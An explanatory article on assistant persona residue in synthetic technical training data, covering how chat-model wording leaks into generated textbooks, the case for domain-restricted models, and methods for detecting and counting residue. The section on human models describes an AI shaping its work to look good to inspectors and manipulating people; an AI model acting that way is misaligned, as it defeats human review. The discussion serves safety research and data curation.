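# Assistant persona residue in synthetic technical datasets

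## What synthetic technical data is and why its author matters

Synthetic technical data is text about mathematics, science, engineering or programming that one language model writes and developers use to train another. Most of it consists of textbooks, exercises with worked solutions and step-by-step reasoning. The model that writes it is usually a chat model, trained to answer people as a helpful AI assistant, and that role can leave traces, called persona residue, in text written for other purposes. Persona residue matters most to anyone who wants a model that knows a lot of physics and very little about people or AI systems.

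### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a network trained only to continue text. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of writing, and training adjusts it to give more probability to whatever came next at each point. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, which a model can only continue correctly if it has some procedure for long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants, it needs some representation of David's motives. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate in this way personas, and a base model can simulate a great many, including politicians, forum posters and fictional robots.

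A chat model is a base model that has been trained further, in a stage called post-training, to answer users as an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, then adjust the model until the assistant's turns come out the way they want. According to Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) in *The Assistant Axis*, this usually involves practice on curated conversations, reinforcement learning against a reward model trained to predict human ratings, and training against a written specification of good conduct. The result is the assistant persona, the character that a chat model presents by default, with its own voice, manners, stated identity and values. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) explains that, given enough representative data, a base model's continuations approach the distribution of what people wrote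 in a given context, whereas post-training aims for similar answers to the same prompt, in one consistent voice.

The word "persona" is used loosely in this field. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the set of underlying characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have a single persona. By this definition, a chat model that switches from conversation to writing a chemistry textbook is still the same speaker, unless something in the prompt makes it take on another character.

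Some evidence suggests that technical work does not move a model away from its default assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles, recorded the models' internal activity for each role, and looked for the main direction along which the roles differed. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end of that direction and consultants and reviewers were at the other, with the default assistant close to the consultants' end. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept the models in the default persona, while emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues measured conversations, not bulk generation of textbooks, so applying their findings to textbooks is a guess, but a request for a worked example in statics looks much more like the tasks that kept the models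 in the default persona.

Self-conception is narrower than persona. It is what a model represents and says about itself: that it is an AI, who made it, what it can do and what it wants. A cheerful tone is part of the persona but isn't a claim about the speaker. A self-conception can also be inaccurate. Marks and colleagues report that when someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model from the AI company Anthropic, why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A reader would take the answer for ordinary popular science, but as training text it also implies that its author is human.

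### Teachers, students and what they exchange

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the teacher answers each training problem eight times, a program grades the answers, and the student trains on the correct ones. In mathematics, this left 57,380 examples from one teacher and 64,767 from another. The mathematics grader checks only the final answer, so a correct answer passes even when it is surrounded by an assistant's pleasantries.

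Synthetic textbooks became prominent in 2023 with phi-1.5, a small model trained mostly on them, which matched the scores of much larger models. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger set of 686,000 synthetic books across more than 15,000 disciplines. One chat model, DeepSeek-V3.2, planned the tables of contents, and another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the sections from retrieved source passages. Replacing the human-written books in a training mix with these books raised the resulting model's average score over 28 benchmarks by about one point. Other projects skip the planning and have a model rephrase existing documents one at a time. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) includes a rephrasing prompt that tells the model to write sentences like those in textbooks and Wikipedia and not to add titles, notes or comments.

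Exercises are easier to check than an explanatory chapter because they come with solutions. *It's All Training* (2026), from a group led by the French company PleIAs, describes arithmetic exercises built from about 3,000 templates. A program changes the numbers in each template and recomputes the answer. For programming, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic questions and answers, code reviews and educational explanations as part of a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

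A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *Compress-Distill* (2026) reports 283,335 traces with correct answers from Qwen3.5-397B, on questions in mathematics, science, logic and medicine. The traces averaged about 4,700 characters for school-level word problems and 18,700 for a set of very hard science questions, so most of the text a student model trains on in such data is reasoning rather than answers. Traces often sound like a person thinking aloud, and sometimes researchers want them to. For example, the prompt in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) instructs the teacher model to begin its reasoning with "Okay, ".

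### The case for a model that knows little about people

Developers train a domain-restricted model only on chosen subjects, here technical ones, and exclude text about people and AI systems as far as they can. The argument for building one predates the use of chat models to write training data. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urged safety researchers to put more work into AI that does without "human models", meaning learned models of human preferences, approval or thinking.

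Their leading reason is that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI can model the people checking it. Suppose an AI designs the transit system for a new city and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about its inspectors, a design that looks good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If the AI also has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have put some of its work into making the design look good, and the inspection is no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the material, which raises the score but makes it a weaker measure of what the student knows.

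Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that bugs do less damage when they have nothing to do with human preferences. If a programmer gets a sign wrong and the system pursues the opposite of its objective, the result is less harmful when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns what people value. A system without a good psychological model of people is also less able to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant added two more speculative concerns. A detailed enough model of a person might have experiences that matter morally, and a system that predicts goal-directed beings might end up containing goal-directed parts, though they thought the extra risk from the second was small.

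Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made the idea more specific and called it STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to make sure that it was not modelling anything outside that domain. Such a model should be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour. Hubinger also thought that modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become an agent itself, so leaving humans out could make dangerous goal-seeking easier to prevent.

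Hubinger did not present this as a complete solution. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably still have aims that put it at odds with people. A model that reasons only about what is in its sandbox could also build other models that reason about things outside it.

The main objection, which both works acknowledge, is that a model restricted in this way may not be very useful. Human preferences are the usual source of information about what a good output would be. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that without them, somebody has to turn each useful task into a specification that does not refer to people, and that even a system that had mastered theorem proving would leave open how to use it to get a better future. Hubinger thought that confining an advanced system to technical problems could massively limit its usefulness, while allowing that some of those problems, such as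 protein folding, might be more valuable than anything else AI could do. STEM AI could not help align other AI systems with human wishes, because that requires thinking about humans. Hubinger feared that the technology it produced might make advanced AI easier to build but no easier to make safe.

The strength of this objection depends on what the model is for. A domain-restricted model would make a poor general assistant, but it would lose much less as a tool for proof search or protein design. Tools like these make the question of training data worth pursuing.

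### Where the text would come from

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. That doesn't help with a language model, which needs a great deal of text. There isn't enough human technical writing to meet this need. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) describes a shift to a regime in which human text of every kind falls far short of what training now requires. Human technical writing also contains a lot of information about people. Textbooks have prefaces and historical notes, word problems are about shoppers and commuters, and a good answer on a programming forum may open with a guess about what the questioner was trying to do. Even puzzles contain information about their designers, as Kumar and Garrabrant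 observed. Removing all this information would shrink a supply that is already too small.

Synthetic text seems to answer both complaints. Its quantity depends mainly on the computing budget, and its subject matter depends on the prompt and the source documents. *It's All Training* gives an example from telecommunications, a field with little specialised data. The researchers expanded about 93 million tokens of Wikipedia articles and technical standards into about 460 million synthetic tokens. Further training on the synthetic tokens raised a small model's accuracy on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%.

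Even if a developer keeps every mention of people out of a corpus, text written by a chat model still comes from a system fitted to human approval and trained to have a character. The usual chat model has been shaped throughout by a reward model that predicts human ratings, which is very nearly the example Kumar and Garrabrant gave of a human model. Only experiments can settle whether any of that influence survives in a chapter on thermodynamics. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that it would be unwise to rule this out, though none of them tested it directly.

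The main experiment in *It's All Training* is the plainest case. The researchers trained models from scratch on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that other models generated, mostly from Wikipedia articles. These models follow instructions without separate chat training. Models of the same size and design trained on human text could not give valid multiple-choice answers until after post-training. The assistant-like behaviour was deliberate. A fifth of the corpus's factual questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, and the source material includes some documents about the model itself. The result therefore tells us little about accidental residue, but it shows that ordinary next-word training alone can make a model behave like a chat model, if the text is of the right kind.

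Minder and colleagues changed models' values rather than their manners. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also wrote the textbooks of Tao and colleagues, write short first-person reflections based on a list of principles. They inserted these into about a tenth of the documents in a training corpus, which added only about 0.55% to its length. After identical post-training, models that had seen the reflections from the start followed the principles better than models that had seen none, and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted. Unlike an ordinary textbook, however, the reflections stated their values openly, and a special marker tied them to the assistant. The benefit also shrank when post-training did not match the persona.

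*TraceForge* (2026) kept one teacher's answers fixed and changed only the system that wrote the reasoning traces. The student scored 3.66 and 6.61 on two coding benchmarks with one set of traces, and 59.15 and 60.05 with traces in the style of its own model family. With a gap that wide, the weaker student had probably mostly stopped producing usable code, which is a cruder failure than picking up another system's tone. The result concerns skill rather than character, but it shows that who writes the traces can matter a great deal even when the answers are the same.

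People can check whether a synthetic technical corpus mentions the assistant or speaks in its voice by reading or searching it. To find out whether a student model acquires anything from the text, such as a manner, a value, or a belief that it is somebody's AI, someone has to train a student and test it. A few hundred sentences containing "as an AI" might have no effect among billions of tokens, while a corpus with no such sentence might still change a student through its tone or through statistical patterns that no reader would notice.

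## How the assistant's voice enters textbooks and exercises

A developer who wants a synthetic textbook chapter usually asks a chat model for one and saves the answer. The assistant's voice gets into the text because the model writes the chapter the same way it would answer someone who needs help with homework.

Hugging Face's *Cosmopedia* (2024) is a large, documented case of a chat model writing educational text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to write textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles. The dataset contains over 30 million files and 25 billion tokens, and generating it took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The files average about 830 tokens, or little more than a page. Cosmopedia therefore resembles a collection of 30 million separate replies, each with an opening and an ending where an assistant's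 conversational habits can appear.

An assistant's reply can leave three kinds of residue in a dataset. Explicit residue is wording that mentions the assistant or plays its role, such as "as an AI", a refusal or an offer of further help. Stylistic residue is tone and form that do not mention an AI, such as hedging, cheerful openings and self-talk. Hidden residue consists of statistical patterns that readers and content filters do not detect but that can change a model trained on the text. The boundary between explicit and stylistic residue is somewhat unclear. "Here is the chapter you asked for" does not mention an AI, but it is explicit because it plays the role of an assistant handing over its work. "Waves are everywhere!" is stylistic because only its cheerful tone resembles an assistant's.

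### Choosing a topic

The pipeline starts from a seed, which can be a topic, a keyword or a whole document. For Cosmopedia, Hugging Face grouped samples of web text by topic and tried to cover the range of subjects in large web datasets. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) started from random keywords in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (Chen, Waheed et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to extract topics and keywords from Wikipedia pages, which gave 620,000 topics after deduplication.

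If the seed is a recent web page, a chatbot may have written it, and the generating model can copy stray assistant wording from it. When a chat model chooses the topics, its choices also shape what the text treats as part of the subject, which is less obvious than copied wording. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) entered only the name of a domain, such as "biosecurity". GPT-4o-mini, a chat model from OpenAI, named ten subdomains and wrote 20 bullet points for each subdomain at each of four reading levels, then five chapters for every bullet point, 4,000 in all. The researchers wanted the text in order to make other models forget the domain, but the method is the ordinary one for synthetic textbooks.

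One published excerpt from the biosecurity textbook recommends a "more ethically sound approach" that involves local communities and indigenous peoples. Another describes the place of tea in daily life in many Asian cultures. A developer trying to keep people and their values out of a corpus would not want either excerpt, though both may be good textbook material. A search for assistant phrases would not flag them.

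### Writing the prompt

Next, the developer turns the seed into a request that names a format and usually an audience. In a post about Cosmopedia, Hugging Face called this step crucial, because varying formats and audiences helps cover many topics with few duplicates.

Zhu and colleagues printed their prompts in full. The system message, a standing instruction that comes before the request, describes the model as an "expert and seasoned scholar" with more than 20 years of academic experience in the domain. The request then asks for "an engaging, accessible, and age-appropriate textbook" for a given audience, from elementary school pupils to PhD students.

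The scholar is a human character, so the model is now an assistant playing a scholar. This could add a different kind of residue, such as an anecdote from a teaching career that never happened. It is also unclear how far the role displaces the assistant persona. In the role-playing experiments of Lu and colleagues, consultants and reviewers were close to the default assistant, and a seasoned scholar probably is too. If so, the instruction changes the model's stated biography more than the way it writes.

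The audience affects the tone too. The published excerpts include "Now, let's dive into" and "Let's break down the steps", and a drier passage begins "In conclusion". Many readers would recognise these as chatbot habits, but Zhu and colleagues had asked for engaging prose, and a human author writing for ten-year-olds might well have used the same phrases. We can't tell from a single excerpt which explanation is right.

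Zhu and colleagues tested how much each step of their pipeline, including naming an audience, reduced repetition. They removed the steps one after another and measured repetition with Self-BLEU, a score that rises as the texts in a collection share more wording. For biosecurity, the score rose from 0.758 to 0.880 without the detailed bullet points, and to 0.899 when they dropped the audience as well. By this measure, the bullet points reduced repetition much more than the audience did. But Chen and colleagues got their best-performing students from prompts that varied both style and audience, so most developers have a reason to keep the audience in.

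### Sampling the reply

Software then places the request in a chat template, a fixed format that uses special markers to show who is speaking. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. During post-training, the text after that marker was always a reply from the assistant, so the model now gives high probability to whatever such a reply would contain. While a base model given the first page of a textbook continues the book, a chat model asked for a chapter writes a reply to the person who asked, and the chapter is only the main part of that reply.

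Developers normally keep the reply and discard the request, so the student model may be trained on a document that begins "Certainly! Here is the chapter" without the request that prompted it.

People who write prompts know about this problem. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, also from Hugging Face, reproduces a dozen prompts for rephrasing web pages with chat models. Several end with an instruction like "Output only the FAQ, nothing else". A prompt for Wikipedia-style paraphrases instead requires the reply to begin with "Here is a paraphrased version:", presumably so that a program can find and delete that line. Another prompt introduces the web page as "a draft from an AI Assistant", which brings an assistant into the task even when a person wrote the page.

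These instructions do not always work. The same work includes sample documents from its finished dataset, which SmolLM2 1.7B, a very small chat model, generated. One source page was about heart monitors for children. The model was told to output only the FAQ, but the saved document has "Here's the FAQ:" in its opening paragraph and ends with a remark about how the FAQs answer the key questions. When the prompt was for a table, the model instead summarised what "the document outlines" and suggested what "one question could be", phrases that only make sense to someone who has seen the request.

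A larger model would probably produce fewer of these leftovers, but even if only one file in 10,000 had one, a corpus the size of Cosmopedia would contain about 3,000.

Sampling at a temperature below one also strengthens a model's stylistic habits. A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Zhu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. At this setting, an opening word that was three times as likely as another becomes 3^(1/0.7), or about 4.8, times as likely.

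*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared the first ten characters of 10,000 maths problems from each of six small chat models. Of Qwen 3's problems, 7,619 began with "Problem:", and the full set had only 40 different openings, compared with 1,897 for SmolLM2. The word "Problem:" is harmless and would teach a student model nothing about character, but the count shows how strongly a chat model can settle on one form.

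SmolLM2 produced better training data than Qwen 3, although its output was less consistently structured. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, every Qwen 3 output had a distinct problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 on the benchmarks, against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's, and Hugging Face chose SmolLM2 to write a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the greater variety of SmolLM2's output. Developers who choose a generating model by these benchmark scores therefore have little reason to prefer the one that follows formatting instructions best, and they may end up with more stray wording.

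### Removing duplicates

Developers then remove near-identical documents. For Cosmopedia, Hugging Face used MinHash, a method that breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and estimates what share of these runs two documents have in common. If the share exceeds a threshold, often around 70 or 80%, developers delete one of the documents. This step can remove a lot of text. *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (2025) describes a dataset modelled on a later version of Cosmopedia, for which the researchers generated 20 million samples and kept 15 million.

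MinHash removes very few pleasantries because it compares whole documents. Suppose two 800-word chapters on different topics share a ten-word opening and a twelve-word offer of help, and the software compares runs of five words. Each chapter has 796 runs, of which 14 come from the shared sentences, so the overlap is 14 out of 1,578 distinct runs, or about 1%. Both chapters stay in the dataset with their pleasantries intact. Bare refusals are short and tend to use the same words, so the software would treat many of them as copies and keep only a few.

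Hugging Face's last step for Cosmopedia was decontamination, which searches for runs of words that also occur in benchmark tests. This helps keep benchmark questions out of the training data, but it doesn't catch an assistant's sign-off, which isn't a benchmark question, or check for hidden residue.

### An annotated exercise

The solution below is a constructed example, not model output. The exercise concerns a 0.50 kg mass on a spring of stiffness 8.0 N/m, with a drag force equal to 1.0 kg/s times the velocity. The task is to determine whether the motion is underdamped, find its angular frequency, and calculate how long the amplitude takes to halve.

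| Line of the solution | Mark |
|---|---|
| What a great problem to practise on! Let's dive in. | Opening pleasantry (stylistic residue) |
| The equation of motion is mẍ + bẋ + kx = 0. | Plain physics |
| We divide by m and define γ = b/2m = 1.0 s⁻¹ and ω₀ = √(k/m) = 4.0 rad/s. | Plain physics |
| Since γ is less than ω₀, the motion is probably underdamped. | Hedge (stylistic residue) |
| The angular frequency is √(ω₀² − γ²) = √15 ≈ 3.87 rad/s. | Plain physics |
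| As an AI, I can't time a real spring, but the amplitude halves in ln 2/γ ≈ 0.69 s. | Statement about being an AI (explicit residue), joined to plain physics |
| Drag proportional to velocity is only an approximation for a mass moving through air. | Plain physics |
| Let me know if you'd like to see the overdamped case too! | Offer of help (explicit residue) |

The pleasantry and the offer of help can be deleted without losing any useful content. The statement about being an AI is harder to remove because it shares a sentence with the answer to the last question. A filter that deletes sentences would also remove the answer, and one that deletes whole documents would discard a correct solution.

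The hedge may be the worst line in the solution for a student that is supposed to learn physics. Motion is underdamped by definition when γ is less than ω₀, so there is no uncertainty for "probably" to express. The line teaches a small falsehood about how certain the result is, and a search for mentions of AI would not find it.

The table does not mark hidden residue. If there is any, it could be in the lines of plain physics, for instance in which round numbers the author tends to use or which of two equivalent phrasings comes first, and a reader could not identify it.

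### What only looks like residue

Some ordinary features of technical writing look like persona residue, but removing them damages the text. The most common is the mathematician's "we". In "we divide by m", "we" means the author and the reader, working through a derivation together. This convention is much older than chatbots. It implies nothing about what kind of being the author is, unlike "our biology", which Marks and colleagues found in a chat model's answer about sugar.

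Honest statements of uncertainty are also legitimate. The line about drag in the example qualifies a claim, as the "probably" does, but it describes a real limit of the model, because drag on an object in air is roughly proportional to velocity only at low speeds. A useful test is whether the doubt is about the subject or the author. "This approximation fails for large angles" would be true whoever wrote it. "I may have made a mistake, so please check with an expert" is about the author, and an assistant could attach it to any answer.

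A chapter about chatbots may contain many of the phrases that a filter looks for. It may quote "As an AI language model, I cannot" to explain what a refusal is, as a human author would also have to. Developers of a domain-restricted model would still exclude the chapter because it is about AI systems, but they should count it separately from a physics chapter where the same words appear by accident. Only the physics chapter is evidence that the generating model's persona leaked into the text, and only there would a better prompt have helped.

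## Finding and counting explicit residue

Explicit residue is the easiest kind to search for because it consists of particular words. The five main ways to find it, from cheapest to most expensive, are phrase lists, repeated-phrase filters, trained classifiers, a language model acting as a judge, and human reading. Each method can be measured by its precision, the share of flagged documents that contain residue, and its recall, the share of affected documents that it flags. Developers lose good text when precision is low and leave residue in the dataset when recall is low.

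Most measurements of precision and recall come from research on refusals, because safety researchers need to know when a chat model has declined a request. Refusals are only one form of explicit residue, so these figures are a rough guide to other forms.

### Phrase lists

A phrase list is a set of strings such as "As an AI" or "I cannot". A program flags every document that contains one of them, which takes very little compute even for millions of documents.

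Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, used string rules of this kind to clean CORGI, a set of educational questions and answers written by ChatGPT. They had the model extract about 5,600 concepts from university catalogues and a secondary school curriculum covering 45 subjects, then applied 19 question templates to each concept to produce about 107,000 examples. Rules matching phrases such as "As an AI" removed 1–2% of the samples. A separate relevance filter, which checked each question against passages from Wikipedia, removed 40–50%.

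The 1–2% figure covers only the samples that the rules matched, and the rules could have missed many affected samples. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of whether chat models will write out the sequences of toxic proteins, compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels. Two people labelled 200 responses from 32 models and judged 94 of them to be refusals. The list found only 53 of the 94, mostly because the others were worded indirectly. It also flagged 4 of the 106 genuine answers, giving it a precision of 93.0% and a recall of 56.4%.

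Overall, the list classified 77.5% of the toxin responses correctly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of responses to a different set of prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that a list will be as accurate on a new dataset as on an old one.

A phrase filter's accuracy also depends on where in the response the phrase occurs. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a hand check of 67 responses that a phrase filter had flagged in a test of bias about nationalities. All 54 responses that opened with a listed phrase were refusals, but four of the 13 with the phrase further in were real answers. Searching only the openings would therefore have removed all four false alarms but missed nine refusals. This approach works less well for technical text, because remarks like "As an AI, I can't time a real spring" tend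 to come in the middle of a solution, and offers of help come at the end. Punctuation can also cause misses. One response matched only after the researchers had standardised its apostrophes, because a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe doesn't match the curly one.

### Repeated-phrase filters

A phrase list finds only the wording its author thought of. A repeated-phrase filter instead counts every short run of words in the dataset and flags those that are too common.

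In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on conversations and Reddit-style posts from an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The model kept opening with lines like "Certainly! Here's a Reddit-style post..." despite instructions not to, so the researchers stripped these preambles with a pattern-matching program. They then discarded any document that contained a 5-gram (five words in a row) found in more than 5% of documents, or that repeated a 5-gram more than twice.

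By their account, all the cleaning steps together removed roughly half of the raw generations. The conversations fell from 214,528 to 105,128, a loss of 51%, and the posts from 154,432 to 109,639, a loss of 29%. Neither figure measures residue, because some documents were removed for being unusually long or short, and a few because a judge could not choose between two candidate replies. Stripping a preamble shortens a document without removing it, so the clearest residue in the dataset does not show up in these totals.

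Banerjee and colleagues print one conversation that they kept and one that the filter discarded. The user starts both with "I've been thinking a lot about", so that phrase can't have been why the filter discarded the second. In the discarded conversation, the assistant answers "I'd be happy to help with that!", which may have been the overly common phrase that the filter caught.

The 5% threshold is high for finding residue. In a set of 10 million documents, the same sign-off could appear in 400,000 and still pass. The filter can also discard harmless text. When *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* examined 1,000 maths problems from the Qwen 3 model, 115 began with identical text. If that text was at least five words long, the 5% rule would discard all 115. In a mechanics textbook, "the equation of motion is" could also easily cross the threshold. Repeated-phrase counts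 are probably more useful for discovery. A person can read the few hundred most common 5-grams, pick out those that sound like an assistant, and add them to the phrase list.

### Classifiers, judges and readers

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It can recognise an indirect refusal that contains none of the listed phrases, but it needs a lot of examples. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) generated 8,000 refusals in each of 13 categories, then varied the requests and replies to produce 7.17 million samples. A classifier trained only on refusals may not recognise "Here is the chapter you asked for", which is residue but not a refusal.

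The classifier tested in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* agreed with people 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching on the same prompts. A model fine-tuned to detect refusals found 87 of the 94 in the toxin responses, many more than the phrase list did, but it also flagged 13 genuine answers.

The next option is to have a general chat model judge each document against written criteria. GPT-4o found 84 of the 94 toxin refusals and flagged only two genuine answers. The researchers still used the fine-tuned model for their main experiment because they considered GPT-4o too expensive for about 20,000 responses. Open models have made judging much cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid about $1,053 for an open model to compare 105,882 pairs of replies 32 times each, or about 31 cents per thousand judgments. At that rate, judging 10 million documents once each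 would cost about $3,100. Textbook pages would cost somewhat more because they are longer than those conversations.

A judge that uses criteria written for refusals can miss residue. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) sets out rules for cases that keyword matching gets wrong. One rule counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. This works for checking whether a model gave harmful help. But a solution that begins "As an AI, I can't replace a qualified engineer" and then calculates the load correctly would also count as compliance, and the disclaimer would stay in the training data. A judge looking for residue needs to be asked whether the text calls its author an AI or mentions a user or a request.

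Human reading is the standard for testing all the other methods, but people also disagree. The two people who labelled the toxin responses agreed on 90.5%. For *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), three people labelled 50 responses, and each pair agreed on 82–90%. An automatic panel matched the majority on 45. It labelled the other five as refusals when the majority did not, and the readers had split two to one on each of them. Some apparent errors by automatic detectors are therefore cases with no clear answer.

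Reading is also slow. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 125 hours to read 3,000 pages as long as those in Cosmopedia. Neither reading nor any of the faster methods will find hidden residue.

### Counts in mathematics, code and science data

Few published counts of explicit residue in technical datasets exist. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, provides one of the more informative. The developers filtered their reasoning data, which included mathematics and code, in several phases. One phase removed mentions of knowledge cutoff dates and text that identified a particular model as its author or recipient. Each phase removed between 0 and 1% of the data from most sources. The developers add that preserving a model's identity after heavy distillation takes a meaningful amount of work on data and system prompts, so the problem was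 not negligible even though the count was small.

Other projects describe their filters but leave the amount of residue unclear. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), which covers tasks a model performs by typing commands into a computer, lists a filter for "identity leaks" alongside one for responses containing Chinese characters. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a group of Japanese models, describes removing generated samples in which the question was about the model itself, because separate datasets handled identity. That rule applies only to the subject of the question, so it would not remove a physics solution with a stray "as an AI" in it. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* describes filtering its textbooks only for extreme length, to avoid "overly sanitizing the data", so any pleasantries in chapters of normal length presumably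 went into training.

CORGI and Olmo 3 suggest that simple filters typically flag no more than 1 or 2% of educational and technical text. The rate depends heavily on the generating model. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes hate speech written by eight chat models for detection research. After a keyword filter had removed the plain refusals, a second filter looked for comments such as "As a language model...", added disclaimers, and text that discussed hate speech instead of imitating it. It flagged a further 8.6% of outputs overall, from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude. Requests for hate speech provoke far more of this commentary than requests for textbook chapters, so these percentages are of little use for estimating rates in technical data. But the 140-fold gap between Gemini and Claude means that a count from one teacher model is poor evidence about another.

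### From hits to prevalence

Prevalence, the share of documents that contain residue, follows from the hit rate once the precision and recall are known. Multiplying the hit rate by the precision gives the share of documents that the detector flagged correctly. Those are only some of the affected documents, and recall says what fraction of them, so dividing by recall gives the total:

prevalence = hit rate × precision ÷ recall

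Suppose a phrase list flags 1.5% of a dataset of 10 million documents, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6. The prevalence of residue is 0.015 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 0.02, or 2%, which is 200,000 documents. The list flags 150,000 documents, of which 120,000 contain residue and 30,000 are clean. Deleting every flagged document therefore leaves 80,000 affected documents in the dataset. A second search with the same list would find nothing, and the developer might conclude that the data was clean.

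The formula only works if precision and recall are measured on the dataset in question. Precision in particular depends on how common residue is. In the toxin study, 47% of the responses were refusals, so there were few genuine answers to flag by mistake. The last column below shows what each detector's precision would be if its error rates stayed the same on a dataset where only 2% of documents were affected.

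| Detector | Refusals found, of 94 | Genuine answers flagged, of 106 | Precision in the study | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 53 | 4 | 93.0% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned model | 87 | 13 | 87.0% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 97.7% | 49% |

Even GPT-4o would be wrong about half of the documents it flagged. I don't expect the error rates to carry over exactly.

Similar string rules match only 1–2% of CORGI in total, less than the 3.8% of genuine answers that the phrase list wrongly flagged in the toxin study. Ordinary lessons evidently produce fewer false positives than answers about toxins.

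Measuring precision is easy because a person can read a few hundred flagged documents and count the mistakes. Recall is harder to measure because the missed documents are scattered among those the detector passed. In the worked example, 80,000 affected documents remain among 9.85 million, or about 1 in 123, so a person would have to read roughly 1,200 to find ten. The effort matters because the prevalence estimate is sensitive to recall. If recall were 0.3 instead of 0.6, prevalence would be 4%, and 280,000 affected documents would remain.

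A random sample with no residue puts an upper bound on how common residue is in the dataset. If a share p of the documents is affected, the chance that n random documents are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence bound, which is close to 3 ÷ n. For 3,000 clean documents, the bound is about 0.1%, or 10,000 documents in 10 million. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean documents.

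This bound assumes that the reader catches every instance. If a phrase list with a recall of 0.6 replaces the reader, the bound for a clean sample of 3,000 rises to about 0.17%. The sample also has to be random across the whole dataset, because 3,000 clean algebra exercises can't be used to estimate residue in the biology chapters.

### Deleting, trimming and rewriting

Deleting the whole document is the simplest remedy and the most wasteful. It makes sense for a bare refusal, which has no technical content. Deleting an 800-word chapter to remove a ten-word sign-off discards 790 words of good text.

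Deletion can also change the dataset's mix of subjects. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 chapters on mechanics, of which 1% contain assistant wording, and 1,000 on toxicology, of which 30% do because the chat model keeps adding warnings. Deleting the affected chapters shrinks the dataset by only 3.6%, but removes 30% of the toxicology chapters. The remaining toxicology chapters are the ones that didn't trigger warnings, so the assistant's caution still affects what the student learns about toxicology, even though no sentence in the data expresses it. Developers can check for this by comparing deletion rates across topics, and can replace the lost chapters with text from another model or a different prompt.

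Deleting only the offending sentence keeps most of the chapter. *Olmo 3* did something similar with web pages, removing lines with boilerplate such as "items in cart" and then dropping any page that lost too much text. Sentence deletion works well for greetings and sign-offs, which usually have a sentence to themselves. It fails when the residue shares a sentence with the answer, as in the spring exercise. It also requires a detector that can locate the residue within a document, which a phrase list can do but a classifier that scores whole documents cannot.

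A language model can make finer cuts. *UltraX* (2026) describes a cleaning pipeline whose prompt tells the model only to delete noise, never to paraphrase, summarise or rearrange, and to leave clean text unchanged character for character. This helps with residue because a program can check that everything in the output appeared in the input in the same order. The model can still delete too much, but if it adds a greeting of its own, the output will fail the check.

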